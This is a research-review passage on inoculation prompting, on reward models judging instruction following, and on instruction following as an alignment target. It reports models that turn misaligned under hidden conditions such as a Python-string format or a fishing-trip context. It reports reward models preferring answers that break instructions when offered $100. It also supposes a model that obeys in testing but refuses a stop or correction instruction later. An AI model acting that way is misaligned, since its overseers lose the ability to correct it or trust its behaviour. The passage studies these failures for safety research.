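*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returned more strongly with prompts that produced internal states similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity between the prompts' text did.

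Some of the protection may have little to do with what the prompt asks for. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* revisits seven of the earlier set-ups and adds irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. Some of these also suppressed what the model had learned, presumably because the model associated its new behaviour with the fixed text. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also restored the unwanted one. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues had found irrelevant prompts much less effective. The new results vary between set-ups and rest on one training run per data point, so it is unclear how much of the original effect they explain.

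Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models learned to ignore a prompt that never changed, while these models learned to behave differently whenever their prompt was present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. It gives the other examples neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions to reject the inoculation prompt.

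Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning on its own models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which should reduce the problem because the prompt has already produced the behaviour it describes. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 on its own responses, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. Prompts that were only similar no longer had any effect. However, Qwen3-32B did not benefit in a related test.

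### Models that judge instruction following

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) examined the same ambiguity in *Generalization Analogies*, for the reward models that score responses in reinforcement learning. A developer might train a reward model on requests that people can check, such as one for a healthy shopping list, and hope that it also judges responses to requests they can't check, such as one for major advances in AI safety research. Because nobody can test this directly, the researchers built 69 combinations of a training set and a different test set, all with known answers. The model had to choose which of two responses followed the instruction better.

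LLaMA-30B, trained only to judge Python programs, chose the right answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. The researchers also tested cases where following the instruction conflicts with other features of a good answer. In one, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but also mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. But after training on ordinary requests and exam questions, the model often preferred the answer that broke the instruction in these cases. It also favoured correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for wrong ones.

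Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the base model. The trained model's choices matched this rule on 70% of test examples but followed the instructions on only 66%. Good answers in the training sets tended to be more predictable, so the model might have learned predictability as a shortcut. But how well this shortcut worked in training only weakly predicted how often the model made the same mistakes as the rule. The researchers suggest instead, on evidence they call weak, that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in pre-training text, such as an agreeable or helpful character.

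Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but no better on the tests designed to separate obedience from other features. The researchers collected 15 of the hardest combinations in a benchmark called GENIES and measured how much each training method improved on the simple rule:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

*S* is the accuracy after training on the original data, *Z* the accuracy of the simple rule, and *T* the accuracy after training on the same kind of data as the test. A perfect method would have averaged about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%, and the best method, which reads the judgment from the model's internal representations, averaged 12%. Even that method did little better than chance, or worse, on six of the 15 combinations. These averages are a poor guide to typical requests, because the researchers selected combinations on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly.

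LLaMA-30B is obsolete, but newer reward models also respond to features their trainers did not intend. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models disagreed with most human judges in 39.4% of comparisons designed to test for such biases, and preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a slight preference for text from the reward model's own base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in reward models' values to their base models, and found that the differences persisted when the models were trained on the same data. This fits Clymer and colleagues' suggestion about pre-training, but none of these papers tested whether the $100 would still sway a current model.

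### Instruction following as an alignment target

Clymer and colleagues still chose instruction following as the target behaviour because it is simple and developers could use it to specify other goals, for example by telling a model to help users unless their requests are harmful. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes a similar case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities. Developers would not have to define human values precisely and permanently, and they could correct the system when they noticed a mistake. They could also ask it to help keep itself aligned as it became more capable. In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, the same author considers the approach less easy than the earlier piece suggested, but more likely to be what developers try, and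 calls it the main target in current practice.

Instruction following is a practical alignment target because there is evidence that it transfers to new tasks, and developers can't train a model on every request. But it doesn't settle whom the model should obey. A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* points out that it doesn't resolve conflicts between people, and that developers already have to add refusal training, which determined users can get around.

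Good performance on tested instructions doesn't reveal which disposition a model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The share rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Another model, trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

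An instruction to stop or change works only if the model follows it. A model that has learned to imitate a helpful character might follow every such instruction in testing but refuse one in a situation where that character would refuse. This possibility weakens the argument that people could correct an obedient system.

Better tests can rule out some alternative explanations. The $100 offer distinguishes obedience from the imitation of ordinary text, and Lin and colleagues' fake environment distinguished a model that had lost a skill from one that ignored its prompt. But someone had to think of each alternative before testing for it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) offers two tools for a wider search. One looks for unintended behaviour, and the other traces it to patterns in the training data. The paper identified causes for many failures of Tülu 3, whose training data are public.

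Even something as ordinary as the presence of instructions can become a trigger for misalignment, as it did for some models in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, adding a set of instructions to the test questions raised misalignment in every model. The increase was largest in the model with no countermeasure and very small with inoculation prompting.
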